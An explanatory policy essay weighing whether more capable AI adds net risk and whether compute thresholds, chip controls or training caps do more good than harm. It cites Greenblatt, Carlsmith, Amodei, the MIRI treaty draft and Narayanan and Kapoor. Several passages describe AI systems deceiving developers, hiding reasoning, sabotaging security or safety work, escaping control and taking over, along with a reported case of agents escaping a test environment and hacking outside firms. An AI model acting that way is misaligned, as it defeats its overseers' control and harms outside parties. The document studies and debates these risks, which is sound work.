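# Do more capable AI models add to net risk, and would regulating compute then do more good than harm?

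## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large artificial intelligence (AI) models by training them on enormous quantities of text, code and images, using thousands of specialised chips. For more than a decade, developers have put more computing power ("compute") into each generation of models, and the models have become more capable. They write software, find security flaws and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Criminals can use the same abilities, and a system that acts with little supervision can do damage that nobody intended. Some governments have responded with rules based on how much compute a developer uses, or with rules about who may buy the chips.

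A common argument for having governments regulate compute is that each gain in AI capability raises total expected harm, even after subtracting the harm that better AI prevents.

The opening claim is very strong. "Each gain" includes a model that improves only at spotting fraudulent payments, and one such harmless improvement is enough to refute the claim. The version worth disputing is that the next step up in the abilities of the most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier models, adds harm overall. The argument also leaves out several premises needed to reach the conclusion that follows "therefore".

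### Two questions, four positions

The risk question is whether more capable AI leaves the world with more expected harm than it would otherwise have. The policy question is whether regulating compute does more good than harm.

The risk question and the policy question can have different answers. Suppose more capable models are more dangerous, but a new training method lets developers reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute, well below the legal limit. The limit would then be useless even though the danger is real. Some compute rules could also be worthwhile even if more capable models don't add to net risk. If better AI helped defenders exactly as much as attackers, a government might still want large developers to report what they are training, because reporting is a small burden and the next model may change that balance. It might also refuse to sell chips to a military rival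 for reasons unrelated to net risk.

| | Compute rules do more good than harm | Compute rules do more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gains add net risk | Someone who wants to slow or supervise frontier training, and thinks that governments can do it through chips and large training runs | Someone just as worried, who thinks compute a poor measure of danger or expects rivals and cheaper training to undo the rule |
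| Capability gains add no net risk, or nobody has shown that they do | Someone who regards the rule as cheap insurance, or wants it for the information or the strategic advantage it brings | Someone who expects defenders to gain at least as much as attackers, and sees only cost in the rule |

Real authors fit these cells loosely. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, belong in the upper left because they hold that higher capabilities bring higher risks and support a mild kind of rule, which uses compute to decide which models regulators look at first. They name the AI researcher Sara Hooker as a critic. She doubts that training compute tracks risk and warns that compute limits may soon be obsolete. Someone who takes the danger seriously can accept her objection, which would put them in the upper right.

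There is also evidence for the lower row. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) judged existing research insufficient to establish how much risk openly released models added, and thought the added risk was low in some cases. This bears on the risk question but leaves the policy question open. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are, but still call thresholds "imperfect but necessary tools".

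### Marginal, absolute and net risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. Multiplying the two gives expected harm, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of $1 billion in damage counts as $10 million. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the general management standard ISO 31000, under which risk includes opportunities, with the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, under which it covers only harm. The narrow sense is the right one here, because the broad sense would include the profits from AI in the risk calculation and the two questions would no longer be separate.

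In an invented country, attackers attempt 100 serious cyberattacks a year. If 20% succeed and each success costs $10 million, the expected harm is $200 million a year. A developer then releases a model that is good at writing attack code, which lets attackers make 150 attempts a year. If defences stayed the same, 30 would succeed and the expected harm would rise to $300 million. But defenders also use the model to find and patch flaws, which lowers the success rate to 14%. As a result, 21 of the 150 attempts succeed, and the expected harm is $210 million.

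Absolute risk is the total expected harm from all causes, which is $210 million in this example. Net risk is the harm that a capability gain adds minus the harm it prevents. Attackers' use added $100 million in harm and defenders' use prevented $90 million, so the net risk is $10 million. Marginal risk is the difference in expected harm between a world with a given model and a stated baseline world without it. If the baseline is the country as it was before, the marginal risk is also $10 million.

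Marginal risk can differ from net risk, depending on the baseline. Suppose a competitor already sells an equally good model to the same customers. Withholding the new model would then change nothing, so its marginal risk against that baseline is zero. But the advance in capability that both companies have made still costs the country $10 million a year. The baseline may be a world without AI, the AI of an earlier year, the developer's last model or a competitor's, and developers don't consistently specify which one they use, according to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*.

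The example is deliberately sensitive to how well the defenders do. If they had cut the success rate to 12%, the damage would have been $180 million and the net risk minus $20 million. Net risk changes sign at a success rate of about 13.3%. So two people who agree on everything the attackers gained can still disagree about whether net risk is positive, because they estimate the defence slightly differently.

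Much of the evidence concerns uplift, which is how much more often or faster people succeed at a harmful task with a model than without it. Uplift for attackers is only one side of net risk, which can be negative even when that uplift is large, if defenders gain more.

Although people care about total risk, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, argue for measuring differences in risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend on context, so nobody has good grounds for an absolute figure, but a comparison can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how to make such a comparison. Analysts estimate each step of a harmful scenario as it would occur without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimate it again with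 the models available. The method is harder to apply to loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its developers' or users' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct, because a world without AI has no baseline rate of such events.

If a model helps chemists find a drug that saves lives, the deaths it averts are harm prevented, so they lower net risk under the definition above. One could instead leave medicine out of the risk calculation and include it among the benefits that a compute rule would delay. Either approach is fine as long as the same lives aren't counted twice.

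### Training compute and inference compute

In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "compute", the hardware and the amount of calculation it performs for a task. The amount is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one basic arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form like 12345 × 10^-3. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model.

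FLOP, a total number of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip can perform per second. The difference is like that between the distance a car has travelled and its speed. Heim and Koessler calculate that Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

For language models there is a rule of thumb:

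training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. The six has a simple origin. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as many, which makes four more. (In models that use only some of their parameters for any given token, only those count.)

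The rule reproduces an official example. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the European Commission's figure for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens as 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and multiplying the two numbers by six gives the same. Now take a larger, hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

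That is just under 10^25, a legal threshold in Europe. With 17 trillion tokens, the same model would reach 1.02 × 10^25 and exceed it. On A100 chips, 10^25 FLOP takes about 53,000 chip-weeks, or 5,300 chips at full speed for ten weeks. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, so they need more chips or more time. A developer can therefore estimate the total from the model's design or from the hardware and the hours it ran, and the European Commission (2025) allows both methods in its guidelines for model providers.

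People disagree about which training compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, because later adjustments to the model usually took about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew. A recital of the EU AI Act suggests counting the cumulative total instead. The 1% figure dates from 2024, and developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training, so the choice now makes a larger difference.

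Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model after training. Running a model requires only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. For the hypothetical model, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and about 45 billion such answers use as much compute as the whole training run. A limit on training compute does not restrict inference compute, but a limit on chips affects both because the same chips can train and run a model.

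### The rules in December 2026

Compute regulation is any rule that applies to computing power or is triggered by it. Its lightest form is the compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which duties apply. Crossing a threshold is legal, whereas a compute cap is an amount that nobody may exceed.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having high-impact capabilities, and so as posing systemic risk, unless the provider can show otherwise. The European Commission can also designate other models on its own initiative, according to the summary on its *Article 51* page. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains. They must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect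 it against theft and attack.

The EU postponed parts of the AI Act in July 2026 but kept the duties for the largest models on schedule (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce those duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

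California combines a compute threshold with a revenue test. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A small company that rents enough compute to cross the threshold therefore avoids the heaviest duties.

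There is no federal counterpart. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the House of Representatives, would cover developers above the same threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but one of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, is rewriting it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main federal attempts to override state AI laws so far are a presidential order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, none of which is an act of Congress.

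The federal government does regulate chips. Chip export controls require a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, and their strictness has varied a good deal. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers who get access to restricted chips by renting them in overseas data centres. Members of Congress want to go further and permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips and remote access to them.

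Chip monitoring, which means checking where chips are or how they are used, is less developed. Lau and colleagues mention that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips, but this is the company's own policy, and the bills that would require such checks by law are pending.

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a cap on training compute, and such caps remain proposals. In *Taking Control* (2023), for example, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a global cap on the compute used to train any one AI system.

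### The five links

Between "more capable AI is more dangerous" and "so limit compute" the full argument needs five claims:

1. Capability adds net risk.
2. Compute drives capability.
3. The rule holds capability back.
4. Rivals do not undo it.
5. The gain exceeds the cost.

Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect more capable models to cause more harm. Many abilities help attackers as well as everyone else, and people use and rely on capable models more, so their failures do more damage. These reasons don't show that *net* risk rises, because they don't account for how much harm the same abilities prevent.

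The link from compute to capability rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls regularly as training compute increases, though Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. The relation can also change over time through gains in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If that requirement halves in a year, a cap of 10^25 FLOP allows, by the end of the year, a model as capable as one that needed 2 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. The third link then weakens unless the regulator keeps lowering the cap.

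Leakage is the share of a restriction's effect that competitors, evasion, cheaper training or unregulated models undo. If a rule prevents $100 million of expected harm at home but foreign developers bring back $40 million of it, leakage is 40%. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make leakage especially hard to control because no later rule can recall the copies. The last link is the comparison between the rule's remaining effect and its drawbacks, including delayed or lost benefits of AI.

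Someone who gives each link an 80% chance, and treats the links as independent, should give the whole chain only about a 33% chance. This figure is a simplification because links can hold partially. For example, 40% leakage weakens a rule without making it worthless. But the calculation shows why confidence that more capable models add to net risk should not, by itself, produce much confidence in a cap.

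A threshold needs less justification. The EU and California rules do not directly hold back capability, so one can support them without defending the third link. Heim and Koessler want thresholds to give regulators a view of the largest models and to make companies spend money on understanding the risks. Defending such a rule requires showing that the reports and evaluations change what somebody does, and that compute identifies roughly the right models to examine.

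## The view that capability gains add risk and compute should be limited

People who want to limit compute because they fear more capable AI worry mostly about loss of control. They also worry about bioweapons, cyberattacks and mass unemployment. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that humanity would probably survive those. The MIRI researchers want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every intellectual task. If such a system escaped its makers' control, there might be nobody left to correct the mistake.

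The case has five premises:

1. As AI systems become more capable, they become more likely to cause a catastrophe from which humanity cannot recover.
2. Researchers can make that less likely, but they need time to do so before each new generation of systems arrives.
3. Developers who are racing one another will not leave them enough time.
4. Governments can slow the developers down by limiting compute.
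5. The added safety is worth more than the benefits that arrive late.

Therefore, governments should limit the compute that goes into the most capable systems.

### Why the danger would grow with capability

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, describes three mechanisms behind the first premise in Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*

The first is that more capable systems are more likely to be seriously misaligned. Greenblatt uses this to mean that a system strategically deceives its developers and works against them, and that the developers fail to notice or to train the behaviour out. A system needs to reason privately to deceive them this way. Many current models write out their reasoning in text that people can read, but he expects hidden reasoning to improve as models do. He also expects developers to get more of their gains from trial-and-error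 training on long tasks, which he thinks makes misalignment more likely.

Second, people will use more capable systems more widely and give them more authority. When a model makes many mistakes, a company checks its work and limits what it can access. Once the model is reliable, those checks cost more than they seem to be worth, and the company has a commercial reason to let the model run on its own.

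Third, a more capable system can do more harm if it tries. While doing its assigned work, it could quietly weaken a company's computer security or sabotage safety research. It would also have a better chance of escaping the company's control. To take over after escaping, it would still have to outcompete humanity, which Greenblatt considers hard no matter how reckless the company was.

Because these mechanisms multiply each other's effects, a new generation of systems that was twice as likely to be misaligned, had twice as many opportunities to do damage and was twice as likely to succeed at each would pose roughly eight times the risk. Greenblatt therefore expects risk to climb steeply around the point where AI can replace much of human intellectual work.

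Greenblatt guesses that AIs that make AI research three times faster would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The figure rises to about 5% for AIs that make it ten times faster, and to about 25% for AIs just capable enough to automate it fully. All three figures assume that the company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment but still takes precautions that are useful for other reasons. He calls the figures very uncertain and sensitive to the exact properties of the systems.

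Even taken at face value, the guesses don't support the claim that every capability gain matters. Going from three times to ten times adds about five percentage points, and going from ten times to full automation adds another twenty. Someone who believed these numbers would have little reason to hold back a modest model but a strong reason to slow down near full automation.

The figures also leave out developers' countermeasures and the harm that AI prevents, so they don't estimate net risk. Scher and colleagues consider defence but doubt that it will be enough. They argue that some technologies favour attackers, and that biological weapons may be one of them. They add that even where defenders eventually win, AI may be able to attack critical systems before anyone has used AI to secure them. They think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and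 too hard to defend against. This is a forecast, and someone who expects defenders to keep up will reject the first premise.

### The argument from time

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, defends the second premise in a 2026 essay on "capability restraint", his term for holding back AI development for safety. He argues that at each stage of development, somebody has to make sure that the next systems won't destroy or disempower humanity, and that this work will fail if there isn't enough time for it. He says that opponents who admit humanity might need to slow down to survive, but reject slowing down anyway, are planning to die in the scenarios where it does need to.

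One reply is that AI will soon do the safety research itself, and much faster than people can. Carlsmith agrees that this would help a great deal, since human safety researchers are few and slow. But automated researchers also need time, and AI can speed up the work that makes systems more capable too. Suppose a safety problem would take people five years to solve and the next generation of AI is due in 20 months. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, the safety work takes six months but the next generation arrives in two, so the safety team still has only a third of the time it needs.

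Scher and colleagues add that early AI systems may be too weak to solve the safety problem, and that systems strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. They accept that a plan to automate safety research might work if companies were far more careful than they are today, but consider it an irresponsible gamble.

Extra time also helps only if researchers have something useful to do with it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this was the problem with calls for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone competently or act coherently in the world. He writes that studying them for alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, so Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce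 the risk if developers spend it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Carlsmith would not use the time for one long pause, because he doubts that governments could sustain it for decades. Many actors could build dangerous AI, new leaders could pull their country out, and secret research on algorithms is hard to detect. After a shorter pause, the race may resume unchanged.

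He prefers staged approval, in which a developer would have to show that it met a safety standard before each potentially dangerous step. Within a single country, this could work much like aviation regulation. The company would submit its evidence to a regulator that builds no AI, and competitors would never see the company's secrets. The regulator could also adjust the standard if, for instance, unapproved projects were catching up and holding careful developers back for much longer might make things worse.

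Approval is much harder to arrange between rival countries. If an international body with Chinese staff had to judge whether an American system is safe, the staff might need to know how the system works, and the United States would expect that knowledge to reach Beijing. Carlsmith considers letting countries share their secrets freely, but he thinks governments would resist. He also considers having everyone stop with no approval process, which he considers a serious policy failing. Better verification technology might help, but he has no settled solution.

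### Why compute is the thing to limit

A government that wanted to slow AI could try to restrict researchers, ideas, data or machines, and machines are the easiest of these to find. Carlsmith points out that the most advanced AI chips depend on a handful of companies, including ASML, which makes the equipment for printing them, and TSMC, which manufactures them. A frontier training run is expensive and uses thousands of these chips, housed in large data centres that draw a lot of power. Anyone planning a secret run could therefore be caught while obtaining the chips, housing them, powering them or paying for the run.

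A better training algorithm leaves far fewer traces than chips do. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret algorithmic research would be much scarier than monitoring chips. He guesses that a large coalition of countries could use compute controls to prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer, but he is much less confident that they could do so for decades.

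### A treaty with a cap

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already put the idea of a global compute cap into treaty form. Scher and colleagues work the idea out in far more detail, with draft articles and specific limits:

| Training compute | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring, with approved techniques only |
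| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute that triggers duties under the EU's AI Act, and at a hundredth of California's threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would have made training either one illegal. People could keep using existing models. The limits are deliberately low because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and a cap that is too high could be disastrous.

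The treaty would also require owners to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. One H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second, so 16 at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 per second. They would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so breaking the cap on an unmonitored cluster would be impractically slow. But they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so someone could carry out a run that legally required approval without inspectors seeing it.

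Governments would find existing chips by combining sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant ways of monitoring their use. The United States and China would run the system through a council that decides by consensus, and each country could veto the technical body's decisions. That body's director could change the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

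Scher and colleagues expect gains in algorithmic efficiency to weaken the cap. They cite an estimate that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would match one of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. So they would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. They think such a ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

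The halt could last for decades. Members would begin with sanctions against countries that broke the rules or refused to join, and could go as far as disrupting their AI projects. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist. They also admit that the treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they argue that racing to superintelligence would be worse.

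### Halting and pacing

Most of the people who called for slower AI development in 2026 wanted something milder than limits on compute. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The employees wanted Washington to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) explains that the tools are for slowing AI down if it ever becomes necessary. The signatories didn't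 ask for an immediate slowdown, and they didn't mention compute in their central request.

Chip monitoring could well be one of those tools, but pacing doesn't require limiting compute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. A regulator could do that by testing models and refusing to permit those too capable for their safeguards.

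Amodei also wants to pace AI development, which he says does not mean halting training or technical progress. In September he proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but asks for legislation that would limit how fast AI systems can build their own successors. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work. He would also block models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which he prefers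 to compute caps.

Amodei does support other kinds of compute regulation. According to ypyl's (2026) summary, *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts*, his June publication *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring outside testing for models above a compute threshold and letting the government block unsafe releases. He has also backed restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. So he would use compute to decide which models need testing and restrict it to slow China, but American developers could still use as much as they like if their models pass.

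Not everyone who wants a ban defines it by compute, either. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. Casar describes the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control", which defines it by capability. Of these proposals, only the treaties drafted by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues clearly center on a cap on training compute.

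It is unclear how much of the disagreement between supporters of halting and supporters of pacing is about China. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. A pause that included China would address only the first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that all the relevant parties joined. The two camps also disagree about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, whereas Scher and colleagues say even five years might not be enough.

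### Whether the argument assumes the risk it sets out to show

A sceptic could object, with some justification, that the argument takes the danger of extinction for granted. Carlsmith says he is assuming that loss of control is worth taking seriously, and Scher and colleagues say they will not fully defend their view of how hard alignment is.

The argument from time isn't circular, though. Its claim is that being able to slow down is valuable if humanity might need more time to survive, and one can accept that and still think the danger negligible. But justifying a limit on compute requires independent evidence of the danger, and the evidence offered here is thin. Greenblatt's mechanisms are good reasons to expect risk to rise with capability, but they don't show how high it is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which a minority of respondents from top AI conferences, 38%, saw at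 least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything.

Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable, and that governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. That is a fair point if the 10% estimate is roughly right, but the size of the risk doesn't determine how long to wait. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would restrain AI for a risk of 1% or less without asking how quickly safety research reduces it. If another year of waiting made AI no safer, it would do only harm, however large the danger.

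The objection therefore weakens some proposals more than others. Anyone who thinks we might one day need to slow AI down has enough reason to support building the means to do it, as the employees ask. Supporting a shutdown of frontier training now, perhaps for decades, requires much more confidence that the danger is large and that the extra time would reduce it.

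## The view that capability gains reduce risk or leave it unchanged

Someone can accept that AI might do enormous harm and still doubt that holding it back makes anyone safer. The harm may depend more on how people use the models and defend themselves than on how capable the models are. Faster progress may also get humanity through a dangerous period sooner, and a pause may only lead to a bigger jump in capabilities later.

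### Deployment and defences

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer science professor, and Sayash Kapoor set out the argument from deployment in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). (Kapoor also led the study that found insufficient evidence on open models' added risk.) By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed the world over decades. They expect AI capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they don't think this has to end in loss of control.

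Narayanan and Kapoor's main distinction is between capability and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A model might be able to plan a perfect bank robbery, but it has no power over the bank if it can't reach the bank's systems. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will get power whatever its makers do, so they rely on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from getting power. Engineers already know a good deal about how to do that. Security teams give each program access only to what its task requires, and after the Flash Crash of 2010, stock markets added new circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically.

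Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to be slow to hand over important decisions. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most rely on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it relied partly on the doctors' own diagnoses.

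Misuse needs a different argument, because criminals aren't cautious in this way. Harmful and legitimate requests to a model often look the same. A marketer and a fraudster might both ask for a persuasive email, so a model trained to refuse misuse will either frustrate the marketer or miss the fraudster. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences at later stages of an attack, such as filters that catch the email, browsers that block the fake website, and screening of the materials needed for a biological weapon. AI can improve many of these defences. If a government held AI back, determined attackers might train their own tools while defenders went without, and net risk would go up.

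Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and limit the damage. It includes early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and help for software developers who want to use AI to find flaws. They think these measures would be useful however AI develops. They also want more competition and more open models, though they admit these could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They oppose "nonproliferation", their term for using licences, chip export controls or bans on open-weight models to limit who can obtain powerful AI. If thousands of products depend on a few approved models, a flaw in one model exposes all the products built on it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s.

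In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says that many bottlenecks stand between a new capability and its effects, good or bad. The best reply starts from his and Kapoor's concession in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. A hospital may need years to adopt a new model safely, while a criminal can start using it the same day. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more, and on whether society pays for the defences.

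Governments have mostly not invested in resilience so far. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why they have been reluctant, and warn that governments that don't invest may be forced into the drastic measures their essay opposes. They are answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI's unforeseen capabilities could justify stopping companies from releasing some models.

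This is a large concession. In the first section's invented country, a new model lowered expected harm only if defenders got the success rate of attacks below about 13.3%. If they could have done so but didn't, the model made the country more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to think that a capability gain *need not* add net risk, which is a weaker claim than saying it won't.

Locating the danger in deployment is also a problem because models can cause harm during development. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that no customer was using escaped their test environment and hacked into outside companies. OpenAI arguably failed to limit the agents' access, which is the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But such controls then have to work during development too, and in this case they failed at one of the companies best placed to get them right.

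Deception is a harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. They argue that a system has to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones, and point out that Waymo, the self-driving company with the strongest reputation for safety, has done better than its more aggressive competitors. But a system deceiving its developers would behave well on the minor tasks, and Greenblatt expects companies to drop their checks because a model has become reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and note that developers already test for it, can look inside the model, and can use AI to help detect it. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether those methods will still work on much more capable models.

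People also disagree about how far AI can surpass people who have AI tools of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters for how much power AI could gain, because a system that could talk its overseers into anything wouldn't need to start with any access. It is also easy to test badly. Showing that a chatbot can persuade people to give to charity won't settle it, because people often do that willingly.

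Narayanan and Kapoor are most open to being wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that an AI can't remove the outside limits on its power by improving its own design, but they concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity of this kind.

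Narayanan went further in September 2026, when Anthropic published a chart of how much of its AI research its own models were doing. He wrote that growing capabilities needn't be bad for safety as long as people can oversee the process at enough points, but that a fully closed loop could upset this balance. He called the loop "arguably a much more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds". His position is surprisingly close to that of Amodei, who wants legislation to limit how fast AI systems can build their successors. Narayanan sees no sign that an intelligence explosion is near. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, replies to sceptics in general that AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take the possibility seriously. That is a reason to prepare for an intelligence explosion, but it is little guide to how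 likely one is.

### Growth and time spent in danger

If dangerous technology already exists, stopping technological development leaves that danger in place. A world that stopped inventing things today would still have nuclear weapons and face the risk of their use every year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that technological development can therefore lower existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

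The argument depends on the difference between two kinds of risk. *Risk per year of exposure* is the chance that existing technology causes a catastrophe in a given year. *Risk per step of progress* is the chance that making a particular advance causes a catastrophe, however long the world waits to make it.

Suppose the world faces a 0.1% risk each year until it develops the technology to end the danger. If that takes 100 years, the chance of a catastrophe along the way is

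1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

If progress is twice as fast and takes 50 years, the chance is

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%

The same reasoning applies if new technology makes each year more dangerous for a while. Doubling the speed of progress brings the most dangerous years forward, but it also halves the time spent at each level of technology. The yearly risk can therefore rise in the short run while the chance of ever having a catastrophe falls, as Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) explain in an earlier version of the paper.

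They also argue that as people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption is worth less to them and a safe future is worth more, so people should be willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk might then rise and later fall as a society grows, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner suggests in his original paper that humanity may be living in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. He also allows that catastrophe may be unavoidable if the danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research productivity falls fast enough.

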